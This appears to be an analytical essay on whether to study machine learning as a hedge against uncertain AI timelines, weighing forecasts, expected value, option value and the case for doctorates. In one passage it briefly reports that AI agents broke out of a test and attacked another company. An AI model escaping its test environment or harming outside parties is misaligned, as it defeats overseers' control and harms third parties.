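# Studying machine learning as a hedge when AI timelines and outcomes are uncertain

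## The decision and what makes it hard

Machine learning (ML) is the building of systems that improve at a task from data, including today's chatbots and coding assistants. Studying it means learning to train, test and understand such systems. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on the scale of an industrial revolution. Nobody knows when it will arrive or whether it will go well, and some people who take the prospect seriously have wondered whether to spend months or years learning ML as a precaution.

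People may make that choice to protect their own livelihood, to have a good effect on the world, or both. Writers on the subject often appeal to both aims together, but a plan that serves one can easily do nothing for the other, or work against it.

### Where the question came from

Much of the discussion took place on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites whose members often write about AI risk. Raemon (2018), in *"Taking AI Risk Seriously" (thoughts by Critch)*, passed on advice from Andrew Critch, founder of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Critch thought that someone with enough savings to live comfortably for three years should quit their job, study the AI landscape full-time and work out what to do. Raemon estimated that the study would take about six months to two years, so the savings were mostly a cushion. The purpose was to understand what was going on,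 and Raemon noted that readers need not aim to become AI researchers. Critch thought the study was worthwhile even for people who didn't want to work on AI risk, because otherwise they might be completely lost in a decade or two.

Raemon found this "a little extreme", and it does assume that the reader has savings, can direct their own study, and has no comparably important plan already under way. But Critch was talking about having perhaps ten years left. Eight have now passed, so a reader who followed his advice had time to finish studying and then several years to use what they learned.

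A master's student in Amsterdam later asked a narrower question on LessWrong, in *How should my timelines influence my career choice?* The student gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 15 years and had planned to get a doctorate in a safety-relevant area, then work as a research scientist. The alternative was to become an engineer, which takes much less preparation. The student thought the choice depended on personal fit (how well one would do the work compared with others who might do it) and on how much an engineer available next year is worth compared with a researcher available in five or six years.

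On the Effective Altruism Forum, a software engineer explained why they had not followed a careers adviser's suggestion to learn ML. They doubted that they were a good enough programmer to get a research engineering job, even with the extra training. Their spare time was limited and valuable, and they did not know whether they would enjoy the work. So many people seemed to be trying the same thing that a less crowded niche might suit them better. They also worried that ML would narrow their options. None of these reasons depends on when transformative AI arrives, so timelines are only part of the problem.

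### What studying can mean

"Learning ML" can mean commitments that differ in size by a factor of several hundred. In a few tens of hours, most people who already know some mathematics can get a basic understanding of how developers train and test a model. Critch's list of background subjects included statistics and calculus, with multivariable calculus and linear algebra for ML in particular. The basics will probably take longer for someone who starts without any of these.

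Reaching a level that might interest an employer takes longer. The software engineer on the forum guessed 200 to 500 hours. This is one person's estimate, and the engineer could already program, so it is probably too low for anyone who can't. At 40 hours a week, it would take 5 to 12½ weeks. At 5 hours a week, which the engineer said they would struggle to find, it would take 40 to 100 weeks.

A larger commitment than that is a year or more of full-time work, where the main cost is a year's lost pay. A doctorate is longer still, and the Amsterdam student estimated it would take four to five years.

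### Helpful, harmful or irrelevant

Suppose the study goes well. The skill may still turn out to help, to do harm or to make no difference.

One example of ML knowledge helping comes from the autumn of 2026, when METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was advancing AI about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Probably no one could produce such an estimate without a working knowledge of ML. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) named METR's report as the biggest single reason for bringing their forecasts forward, and called for a pause or a slower pace. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi complained that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace all along, and that people should have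 made many of these updates months earlier. So attentive readers may have learned less from the report than the reaction to it suggests.

Harm is harder to assess. Safety researcher Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI in its early years and helped introduce reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), this technique enabled the rollout of modern chatbots. Anyone who thinks faster AI progress is dangerous has to count that as a harm, even if the technique also improved safety. People can reasonably disagree about the net effect, but the case shows that safety work can also be capabilities work, meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful.

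A student who begins a doctorate in January 2027 and finishes in 2031 could find their training irrelevant. Lifland and his co-authors think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027. They define it as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AIs. This doesn't quite imply that human researchers become useless, because the comparison leaves out teams that have both. Still, if they are right, the student's skills would have stopped being scarce about four years before graduation.

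These cases look different depending on whether the aim is to protect one's own livelihood or to benefit the world. Christiano's early work helped his career, even if one thinks the chatbots were a disaster. He went on to lead alignment at OpenAI and has since joined its board. METR's evaluators may help the world by measuring the automation of AI research, yet their own jobs look fairly exposed to that automation. The doctoral student may do nothing to make the world safer and still receive a stipend for four years.

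### Four ideas for thinking about it

*Expected value* is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Studying ML costs 1 unit of whatever the person cares about. The skill then has a 50% chance of helping, worth 10, a 20% chance of doing harm, worth −8, and a 30% chance of making no difference. The expected value of studying is

0.5 × 10 − 0.2 × 8 − 1 = 2.4,

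against 0 for not studying.

*Option value* is the extra value of being able to choose later, when more is known. If the person could recognise the harmful case after studying and leave the skill unused, the loss of 8 would drop out and the expected value would rise by 1.6, to 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. The option to leave the skill unused is therefore worth 1.6.

The *value of information* is how much learning something before deciding improves the expected result of the decision. If the person could learn the outcome beforehand, for free and with certainty, they would study only if it would help. The expected value would then be 0.5 × (10 − 1) = 4.5, which is 2.1 more than the original 2.4. Real evidence is neither free nor certain, so it is worth at most 2.1. This benefit overlaps with the benefit of being able to walk away, so a person who can already walk away gains only another 0.5 from knowing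 in advance.

A *hedge* pays off when the rest of what a person has does badly. Fire insurance is a hedge even though it costs the average buyer money. Studying ML might have a high expected value and still not be a hedge, for instance if ML skills pay well in the same futures where the person's current job is thriving.

### How wide the uncertainty is

A person's AI timelines are their probability distribution over when transformative AI will arrive. Everyone who publishes timelines seems to be predicting a slightly different event, so a forecast means little unless it defines the event.

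The philosopher Toby Ord gives his timelines in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the latest survey of a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting geopolitical events). Lifland's co-authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, who also discussed his views with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Christiano had appeared on the podcast eleven days earlier, in *Paul Christiano* (2026).

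| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, interviewed by Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, absent any slowing down |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, as defined above | Likely in 2027, absent a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
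| Kokotajlo and Erdil, interviewed by Patel, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion (AI speeding up AI research, which yields better AI, and so on) that produces AI more competent than any human expert | Before 2029: Kokotajlo over 50%, Erdil 10–20% |
| Erdil, in the same interview | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Ord, in Forethought, 2026 | AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
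| Expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Most panel members agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050, with quartiles at 2039 and 2065 |

The panel's dates are conditional on the event happening this century, so the unconditional dates are later. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it happens this century gives about a 40% chance by 2050, which puts even odds somewhere between 2050 and 2065. This estimate is rough because it combines medians. The panel's bar is also high, since a commercially available system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The survey closed in May, months before METR's report. The superforecasters' median was only slightly earlier than the panel's, at 2047.

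Forecasts of AI progress can differ by decades depending on how a milestone is defined. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 1,580 published AI researchers in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that respondents put even odds on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and on machines being able to automate every occupation by 2098. The two milestones sound nearly the same, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap, though it thought that differences in definition and wording probably contributed.

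Individual forecasters are very unsure even about when a single, fixed event will happen. Ord emphasizes an earlier forecast by Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaked in 2028 but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median was 2030, and its 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that, across all its questions about AI, about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. Ord concludes that the right response is a broad distribution, and he thinks many slow projects are still worthwhile under one.

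Forecasts also keep changing. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Then in November, Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* describes forecasters moving their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026. A student who began a doctorate in 2023 may still be enrolled after all three shifts.

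The track record gives some reason to lean towards the early dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. Experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and it was mostly company leaders who had been slightly too optimistic. However, Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points to data from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of real tasks that AI can complete. The lengths fall far short of what the *AI 2027* scenario and extrapolations from METR's benchmark imply, and at OpenAI the shortfall grew between June and October 2026. Both findings could hold, since Todd mainly criticises the slower forecasts and Naam criticises the fastest ones. Together they seem to favour a date between those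 of the panel and the AI Futures Project, which is still a very wide range. Zvi, who takes the early dates seriously, puts the chance of the Superhuman AI Researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

The outcome is no clearer. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a median 10% chance, up from 5% a year earlier, and a mean of 18.3%, that future AI progress would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. About a quarter put the chance at 25% or more. Only a tenth of the people invited responded, and AI Impacts suspects that the survey under-represents researchers at the leading companies.

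Timelines matter to a prospective student because the levels of study finish at such different times. Someone who starts in mid-December 2026 and studies full-time could put in 500 hours by the middle of March. At 5 hours a week, the engineer's 200 to 500 hours would end between September 2027 and November 2028. A doctorate would end around 2031. If Lifland and his co-authors are right, only the full-time plan safely finishes before AI research starts to run without people. On Erdil's median, all these plans finish with years to spare. Zvi advises distrusting both plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans that have no fallback if the crucial events come later.

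## Expected value when the deadline is unknown

A plan that would finish too late under short timelines can still be the best plan if it is valuable enough under longer ones. A plan's value under each timeline is harder to guess than the timeline's probability and often matters more, though people argue mostly about the probabilities.

### A sprint and a slow investment

In 2026 a first-year university student posted a worked example on LessWrong comparing two options. One was to study ML full-time, get into technical research as fast as possible and try to contribute to AI safety. The other was to stay in school, build foundations and perhaps help the field grow. The student invented a payoff for each, in units of impact on the world.

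| | Short timelines | Medium timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 5 | 2 |
| Slow investment | 0 | 50 |

At even odds, the sprint is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5 and the slow investment 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 50 = 25. If p is the probability of short timelines, the sprint wins only when

5p + 2(1 − p) > 50(1 − p),

which means p above 48/53, or about 91%. The student thought that anyone so confident about something this uncertain ought to be worried.

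This result depends almost entirely on the 50. If it were 10, the threshold would fall to 8/13, or about 62%, and some people's estimates are already close to that. Anthropic's Jack Clark gives a 60% chance that AI research and development will be automated by the end of 2028. Benjamin Todd said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation he co-founded, that many people at AI companies probably share Clark's view.

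The payoffs under short timelines are also open to challenge. Another LessWrong writer often hears aspiring safety researchers say they may as well do a PhD because they would have no impact if timelines were short, and thinks they drastically underestimate what they could do, especially in governance and outreach. If the payoff is 20 for the sprint under short timelines and 10 for the slow investment under medium ones, the sprint has the higher expected value whenever p is above 29%. But the sprint in the example is into ML, and if governance or outreach is the best use of a short timeline, that is a reason to skip ML.

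*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists picking the option one would regret least as a mistake. With the student's original numbers and 95% confidence in short timelines, the sprint has an expected value of 4.85 and the slow investment 2.5. Someone who wanted to minimise their largest possible regret would still choose the slow investment, because it can forgo at most 5, whereas the sprint could forgo 48. This ignores that the larger regret is very unlikely.

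### How long to study

The student's example allows only two choices, but a person can stop studying after six months, two years or six years. A simple model gives the best length of study. Suppose someone studies full-time for T years, achieves nothing during that time, and then works at a fixed ability a(T). Suppose also that transformative AI has a constant hazard rate h, which is the chance per year that it arrives if it hasn't already, and that the person's work is worth nothing once it arrives.

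The chance of finishing in time is e^(−hT), and someone who does finish in time can expect another 1/h years of useful work. So

expected impact = a(T) × e^(−hT) / h.

Studying for longer raises a(T) and lowers e^(−hT). Expected impact peaks where the two effects cancel, at

a′(T)/a(T) = h,

where a′(T) is the rate at which ability is growing. In other words, it makes sense to keep studying for as long as another month adds a larger percentage to one's ability than the chance that AI arrives during that month.

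Calculating the best study time requires a learning curve. As an illustration, let a(T) = T/(1 + T), so that a person reaches half of their full ability after one year, two thirds after two and four fifths after four. Then a′(T)/a(T) = 1/(T(1 + T)), and the best study time solves T² + T = 1/h. The table applies this to some of the forecasts from the previous section and to two made-up hazard rates. Each row assumes that the event in that forecast would make the person's work worthless.

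| Forecast | Hazard rate per year | Best study time |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano: 1 in 3 within a year | 0.41 | 1.1 years |
| Kokotajlo: 1 in 2 before 2029 | 0.35 | 1.3 years |
| Illustration | 0.3 | 1.4 years |
| Illustration | 0.1 | 2.7 years |
| Erdil: 1 in 2 by 2040 | 0.05 | 3.9 years |
| Ord: 1 in 5 within five years | 0.045 | 4.3 years |

The highest hazard rate in the table is nine times the lowest, but the best study times differ by less than a factor of four. For small h, the best time is roughly 1/√h minus half a year, so even a large disagreement about timelines leads to a fairly modest disagreement about how long to study. Getting the study time somewhat wrong also reduces expected impact only slightly. At h = 0.1, someone who studies for half or twice the best time still gets about 90% of the maximum.

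The learning curve matters about as much as the forecast does. If a person gets halfway to their full ability in three months instead of a year, the best study time falls from 2.7 years to 1.5 at h = 0.1, and from 1.4 years to 0.8 at h = 0.3. Fast learners should stop sooner because they have less left to gain. The software engineer on the Effective Altruism Forum thought it would take at most about three months of full-time study to interest an employer.

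Someone who wants to protect their livelihood also has to count the pay they give up. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, a podcast interview from May 2026, Todd gave the rule of thumb that a person who spends a year becoming 20% more productive would make up that year in roughly four or five years. He said retraining in ML was one way to gain more than 20%. His estimate is slightly generous, because making up the lost year takes five years of work, so the person breaks even at the end of the sixth year. With only five years in total, they would get 4 × 1.2 = 4.8 years' worth of work instead of 5, and would need a 25% gain to break even.

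In the model, a 20% gain is worth a year's study as long as h is below about 0.18. At h = 0.3, the gain has to be at least 35%. Todd was talking about impact, but the same calculation applies to pay if the skill raises a person's pay by that percentage and automation doesn't later erase the increase.

### Rising ability and falling leverage

Leverage, meaning how much difference one unit of good work makes at a given time, doesn't appear in the model yet. It may well fall as more people start working on AI safety. If it falls at a constant rate d, the rule becomes

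a′(T)/a(T) = h + d.

A person should then treat the loss of leverage just like a higher chance that AI arrives.

Todd gave a version of this argument to 80,000 Hours. Some people think that short timelines are the most dangerous and the most neglected, so everyone should act as if they were true. But a college student who expects AGI in 2029 might not have graduated by then, and after ten years of working their way up in government might be 10 or 100 times more able to help. Todd took a rough average of the two views and concluded that people should plan for a slightly longer timeline than the short one. He said that ability rises over time while leverage falls, and that the best year for impact is where the two "cross".

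The crossing point can't be right, because it depends on the units. Suppose that ability follows the learning curve above, and that leverage starts at 1 and falls at a rate of 0.3 a year. The curves cross after 1.6 years. Scoring ability out of 10 instead of 1 moves the crossing to about six weeks. Ability multiplied by leverage is what matters, and it peaks after 1.4 years on either scale, when ability is growing by the same percentage as leverage is shrinking. Todd was speaking informally, and his advice to plan for something slightly longer than the short scenario doesn't depend on where the curves cross.

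The growth rates also explain why he gives different advice to different people. He thinks younger people should generally focus on the medium-term scenarios, while established people, who can't increase their career capital as much, can focus on the short ones. A gain of 10 to 100 times over ten years is an average growth rate of 23% to 46% a year. That is far above the hazard rate that Ord's forecast implies, and even a hazard rate of h = 0.3 falls inside the range. Someone twenty years into a career is unlikely to be growing nearly that fast.

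Prior knowledge has the same effect in the model, where it counts as study already done. At h = 0.1, a person who already knows the equivalent of two years of study should study for another 0.7 years, while a person with the equivalent of three years should start work immediately.

How fast leverage is falling is uncertain, but one reader estimated it in a reply to Lawsen's *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023). The reader thought that the AI safety community was growing by 40% or more a year and would still be growing by 10–20% a year when the danger arrived. On that basis, a year of labour now would be worth 3 to 10 times as much as a year of labour in ten years' time, all else equal, which corresponds to d between 0.11 and 0.23. Adding that to Ord's hazard rate of 0.045 reduces the best study time from 4.3 years to between 1.5 and 2.1 years. On a forecast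 like Ord's, then, the loss of leverage would matter considerably more than the chance of being too late.

The estimate best fits community building, where people who join early go on to recruit others. The reader argued that technical work also gains from an early start, because 100 people working for one year can't achieve nearly as much as 10 people working for ten. Lawsen replied that leverage can also rise over time. People who work just before AGI arrives will know much more about what it looks like, and if a field grows mainly by adding junior people, its experienced researchers may become more valuable.

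### Slow projects and short timelines

Ord applies similar reasoning to projects that take years to produce results. In his essay for Forethought, he estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving by then, so he reduces the book's expected value by 20%. He lists doctorates and major career changes among the slow projects that can have large benefits. When someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it will still be their best about half the time after they account for timelines. The best option is often several times better than the second-best, so it can lose 20% of its value and still be better.

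Ord supports this with his own experience. He hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close, but he turned out to have plenty of time. This isn't very strong evidence, since nobody would be around to tell the opposite story if time had run out. He also grants that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late.

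A constant hazard rate seems to be good enough for forecasts like Ord's and Kokotajlo's. Ord's full forecast implies a hazard rate that starts at about 3.5% a year, rises to 6 or 7%, and drops below 2% after 2038. With those rates and a forty-year career, the best study time on the illustrative learning curve is 3.9 years, compared with 4.3 for a constant rate. Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, which Ord also discusses, gives a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next and 13% during the one after. Under that forecast, the best study time is about 2.6 years.

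However, the formula can mislead someone who is torn between two very different values of h. Suppose they think h is equally likely to be 0.045 or 0.3. If they average the two rates and then apply the formula, they will study for 2.0 years. They should instead average the expected impact under each rate, which leads to 3.7 years of study. A person has many more working years under the low rate, so they gain more by being well prepared for it. This is also why the slow investment did so well in the student's example.

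But the result assumes a year of work is equally valuable under both rates. If leverage falls at 0.2 a year in either case, the best study time drops from 3.7 years to 1.4. So for a beginner, much of the disagreement about whether to plan for short or medium timelines is about leverage.

One reply to Ord's essay argued that most people should focus on short timelines. Its writer estimated a 25% chance that AI research and development would be fully automated within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. The writer thought that work aimed at short timelines has more leverage, even apart from being neglected, because riskier situations leave more room to reduce risk and people can aim their work better at a world that still looks like today's. The writer also thought that such work tends to stay useful if timelines turn out long, and that this is less true of work aimed at long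 timelines if they turn out short.

The last of these points probably holds only partly for ML study. Someone who rushes through the basics in three months can use them for years, but may never get the mathematical grounding that a slower route would have given them. The writer's probabilities correspond to h between 0.12 and 0.14, which gives two to two and a half years of study before allowing for leverage, so someone could accept these timelines and still spend quite a while learning.

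Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions the claim that short timelines have more leverage. It compares full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It also considers how good the future would be if humanity avoided an AI takeover, because preventing a takeover is worth more when what follows is better. On a scale where 1 is close to the best possible future, one person estimated this value at 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035. Another person, estimating separately, put it at 0.044 and 0.068. The two sets of estimates differ by a factor of four or five, but the relative increase from 2027 to 2035 is fairly similar, at 29% for the first person and 54% for the second.

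By this reckoning, a person should focus on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk of takeover by 30–50% more there than in 2035. According to the note, this is plausible for well-informed researchers and policymakers who can start direct work immediately, but funders should probably focus more on 2035, and people trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover should probably focus on timelines of ten years or more. The two estimators admit that they could easily have reached a different ranking on another day, so the ratios are not very reliable.

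Someone who hasn't learned ML yet isn't in the group for whom Forethought finds the short-timelines case most plausible. They can't start direct technical work immediately, though they may have another skill they could use right away.

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), Ord divided such work into kinds that are better done early and kinds that are better done late. Education is better done early, because a person who learns something sooner has more years to use it. Changing course and building a movement are also better done early. Direct research on a particular risk is generally better left until later, because people see distant problems poorly and may work on the wrong one. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. In terms of the model, leverage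 was rising and d was negative.

He made an exception for research that takes many stages, which may need to start early. He also counted education as self-improvement only if its benefits lasted and it needed little upkeep, and studying ML may not meet either condition.

In 2014, Ord relied on surveys in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among leading researchers, so he expected most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years away. His own median is now 2038. The expected date has barely moved in twelve years, so the time remaining has roughly halved. Ord thought in 2014 that the best career advice might shift over the coming decades from movement building to accumulating flexible resources, and then to specialist technical work. By that ordering, there is now less reason than in 2014 to learn ML as a general investment and more reason to learn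 whatever a specific piece of technical work requires.

### The argument about doctorates

Lawsen wrote his essay in early 2023, when he was an adviser at 80,000 Hours. He used forecasts from Metaculus, whose users gave a 9% chance that AGI, as the site defined it, already existed and a 41% chance that it would arrive after January 2029. He reasoned that if work after AGI is worthless, delaying a career by six years leaves it with 41/91, or 45%, of its value. A six-year doctorate would therefore be worth doing if it slightly more than doubled a person's impact.

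This is a simpler form of the timing model, and the 45% figure is exact only if the hazard rate is constant. The same Metaculus forecast gave an 11% chance that AGI would not arrive before 2050, which implies that the hazard rate falls after 2029. If AGI had not arrived by then, people could expect a fairly long period of useful work. Over a forty-year career, the six-year delay leaves roughly 60% of the value, so the doctorate would have to raise a person's impact by about two thirds to make up for the delay.

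Research doesn't have to be useful in every possible world, as one writer told people who think waiting is pointless because AI could arrive next year. If there is an even chance that AI arrives within ten years, a five-year doctorate has about a 71% chance of finishing in time. If the doctorate triples the quality of a person's research, which the writer thought plausible, it still roughly doubles their expected impact.

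Lawsen also objected to treating a doctorate as a pure delay. Doctoral students do research, so he thinks a PhD is more like an entry-level research job than extra years of school. He pointed to a well-regarded paper that Collin Burns produced in the second year of his PhD. If a student produces c a year while studying, the rule becomes a′(T) = h(a(T) − c). With h = 0.1 and an illustrative c of 0.4, or half of what the student could produce after four years, the best study time rises from 2.7 years to 4.0, about the length of a short doctorate. A student who spends the first two years in classes, as some in the US do, gets much less of this benefit.

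A critic replied that none of this shows that timelines don't matter. The critic argued that when timelines are shorter, a PhD should have to suit someone better to be worth doing, and fewer people should do one. Lawsen thought they mainly disagreed about whether anyone should try to work out the ideal number of PhD students in the community. He accepted that very short timelines count against a PhD in some ways. Such timelines are more likely if today's methods simply scale up to AGI, and researchers outside industry find it harder to work on the most advanced models. He also said it looks like a mistake to start a PhD without first checking whether one could go straight into the work. The critic seems right about the title, since going from Ord's forecast to Kokotajlo's latest one cuts the best study time by more than two thirds. But Lawsen's main point was that how well a particular PhD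 suits a person can make an even bigger difference, and the critic agreed that fit is important.

The choice also depends on the kind of work someone wants to do. One doctoral student in AI safety argued that people undervalue PhDs as training for leading research, but thought that anyone who wants to be a strong contributor to experiments should join a good team as a research engineer. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, written by someone who quit a doctorate in technical AI safety in Germany, argues against the degree but accepts that it can be the right choice for some people.

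A PhD also has fixed start dates, so putting off the decision can delay the start by a year. According to *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, people who missed the round in late 2024 would have to wait until September 2026 instead of starting in September 2025. At h = 0.1, a year of pure waiting reduces expected impact by nearly 10%. The loss is smaller if the person spends the year learning or doing useful work.

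The tone had changed by the summer of 2026, when one writer on the Effective Altruism Forum said that a six-year PhD before doing anything useful "seems insane" if the next one to four years are critical. The writer had seen several people who knew very little about AI policy become leading experts on some narrow question within about 12 months. This was possible because many of the questions were so new that nobody had more than a couple of years' head start. Some new topics in technical safety may be similar, but newcomers would usually have to learn ML first.

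### Treating the next few years like a degree

In 2023, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made a plan that didn't require choosing between sprinting and investing. He divided the future into a "midgame", in which AI is a mainstream interest but AGI isn't imminent, and an "endgame", in which companies know they are building transformative models. He planned for four years of midgame, which was shorter than his median estimate, followed by three years of endgame.

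He decided to work at the pace of a first-year student on a four-year degree. Each month is about 2% of the degree, which is too much to waste but leaves time to learn things that will be useful later. He planned to put about 70% of his effort into his current research, about 20% into learning things with no immediate benefit, such as generative modelling (the branch of ML behind systems that produce text and images), and some of the remainder into preparing for the endgame. He had felt exhausted and rushed for much of the previous year, and guessed that this had made him less productive.

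More than three of the four years have now passed. If Lifland and his co-authors are right that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, Shlegeris's planning assumption was accurate, and anyone who adopted it has had time to learn a lot. He also expected that in the endgame researchers would no longer need to construct artificial examples of dangerous behaviour, because they could find frightening ones in the models they already had. This has arguably happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face, as METR described in its report on the incident. But the forum writer who called long PhDs insane thought the midgame was just beginning, and gave recursive self-improvement a 10% chance of being possible within a year.

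A student starting now can copy the method but probably not the four-year figure, which is too long to plan on under the faster forecasts. The 20% is probably more useful, since Shlegeris kept learning while he worked. In the timing model, people achieve nothing until they finish studying, so it exaggerates the downside of learning for anyone who can do both at once.

Shlegeris also expected some skills to matter more in the endgame than before it. He imagined leading a research group made up of AIs, or being someone an AI company is delighted to hire because he has spent four years on the exact problem it faces. The assumption that work is worthless after transformative AI arrives excludes these possibilities. Todd also doubts that assumption, and told The Cognitive Revolution that if AI takes off slowly, there could still be important things to do 10 or 15 years after AGI. *Short Timelines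 Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* adds that even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda could help, because people could give it to future AI researchers to continue. That benefit comes from the written agenda, however, and would remain even if its author's skills became useless.

Dropping the assumption can change the answer a lot. Suppose, for example, that arrival doesn't interrupt anyone's studies, and that the finished skill is afterwards worth as much as three more years of work before arrival. At h = 0.3, the best study time then rises from 1.4 years to 2.7. The three-year value is the doubtful part, because it assumes that AI systems will still benefit from human direction and that the people in charge will give that role to a newly trained student when far more experienced researchers are looking for the same work.

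## Learning in stages, and the case for waiting

In the timing model, a person commits to a length of study at the outset. Most people can do better, because they can stop. Taking a first course in ML makes it possible to take the next one but doesn't oblige anyone to, and someone who finishes their training can still decide not to use it. This works like a financial call option, which gives its owner the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. The owner lets the option lapse if the share turns out to be worth less than that price.

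### A course that may lead nowhere

Suppose, as an illustration, that a first course costs 10 and that the further study needed to make the skill useful costs 40. The finished skill is worth 150 with probability 0.3, nothing with probability 0.5, and −60 with probability 0.2, because in that last case the person ends up doing harm. Someone who commits to everything at the start can expect

0.3 × 150 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.2 × 60 − 50 = −17.

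Now suppose the first course reveals which case holds, and the person goes on only in the good one. They can expect

−10 + 0.3 × (150 − 40) = 23.

The right to stop improves the result by 40, from −17 to 23. Of this, 28 comes from skipping further study in seven cases out of ten, and 12 comes from avoiding harm. Most of the benefit depends on being able to stop early, because a person who could only decide at the end whether to use the skill would avoid the harm but still lose 5 overall. A person can also commit to not studying at all, and compared with that plan, the right to stop is worth 23.

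Studying in stages can make sense even when success is unlikely. The first course is worth taking if the good case has at least a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%), while committing to everything requires about 41% if the chance of harm stays at 20%. The size of the harm also stops affecting the staged plan's value, which would still be 23 if the worst case were −600 instead of −60. These results overstate the benefit of studying in stages, because any real course would give a much weaker signal.

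### What economists learned from students who quit

According to Stange's *An Empirical Investigation of the Option Value of College Enrollment*, Burton Weisbrod was the first to point out, in 1962, that education has option value. In 1973, Yochanan Comay and two co-authors modelled education as a series of stages, where finishing one stage gives a student the right to enter the next. The only uncertainty was a fixed chance of dropping out at each stage, and later incomes carried no risk. Students in the model therefore dropped out through bad luck, not because they had learned something that made them want to leave.

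Stange treats quitting as a choice, and uses this to explain why many American students leave college partway through. Among men, lifetime earnings minus tuition hardly rise with years of college until the fourth year, when they jump. If people knew in advance how college would go, nearly all would do either no years or four. But 28% of male high-school graduates started college and left before finishing the fourth year. Many of these decisions look like mistakes unless the students enrolled partly to find out whether college was worth finishing.

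Stange first gives a simple version with two halves of college. A student knows the net return to the first half, ε₁. The return to the second half is ρε₁ + ε₂, where ρ is how far the first half predicts the second, and ε₂ is a surprise with an average of zero that the student discovers only after finishing the first half. It makes sense to enrol if

ε₁ + E[max(0, ρε₁ + ε₂)] > 0.

The "max" is there because a student who gets bad news can leave and take 0. Suppose, for example, that ρ is 1 and the surprise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $100,000. A person who expects to lose $27,000 in each half should still enrol, because the surprise will sometimes make the second half very profitable. The option to leave is more valuable when there is more uncertainty, and it is worth most to people who would be nearly indifferent about enrolling if they had to commit in advance.

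The full model covers four years of college. Stange estimated it on 2,055 American men, mostly from the high-school class of 1992, using their college transcripts. Students in the model are uncertain about their academic ability, which they learn about from their grades; about temporary events such as an illness or a good job offer; and about the income that more education would bring them. Stange then simulated their choices if they could decide year by year and if they had to commit before enrolling. The option value is the difference in welfare between the two cases.

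The option value came to $14,900 per person in 1992 dollars (90% confidence interval $11,400 to $18,100), or 14% of the total value of being able to go to college. It was as much as $25,000 for students of middling ability but only about $300 for the weakest students, who were unlikely to enrol whatever happened. About 60% of the option value came from what students learned in the first year.

The percentage stayed fairly stable, between 12% and 19%, when Stange changed the model's assumptions, but the dollar figure rose to $44,600 in the least restricted version. No real student had to commit in advance, so all these figures depend on the model being roughly right about what students would have done if they had.

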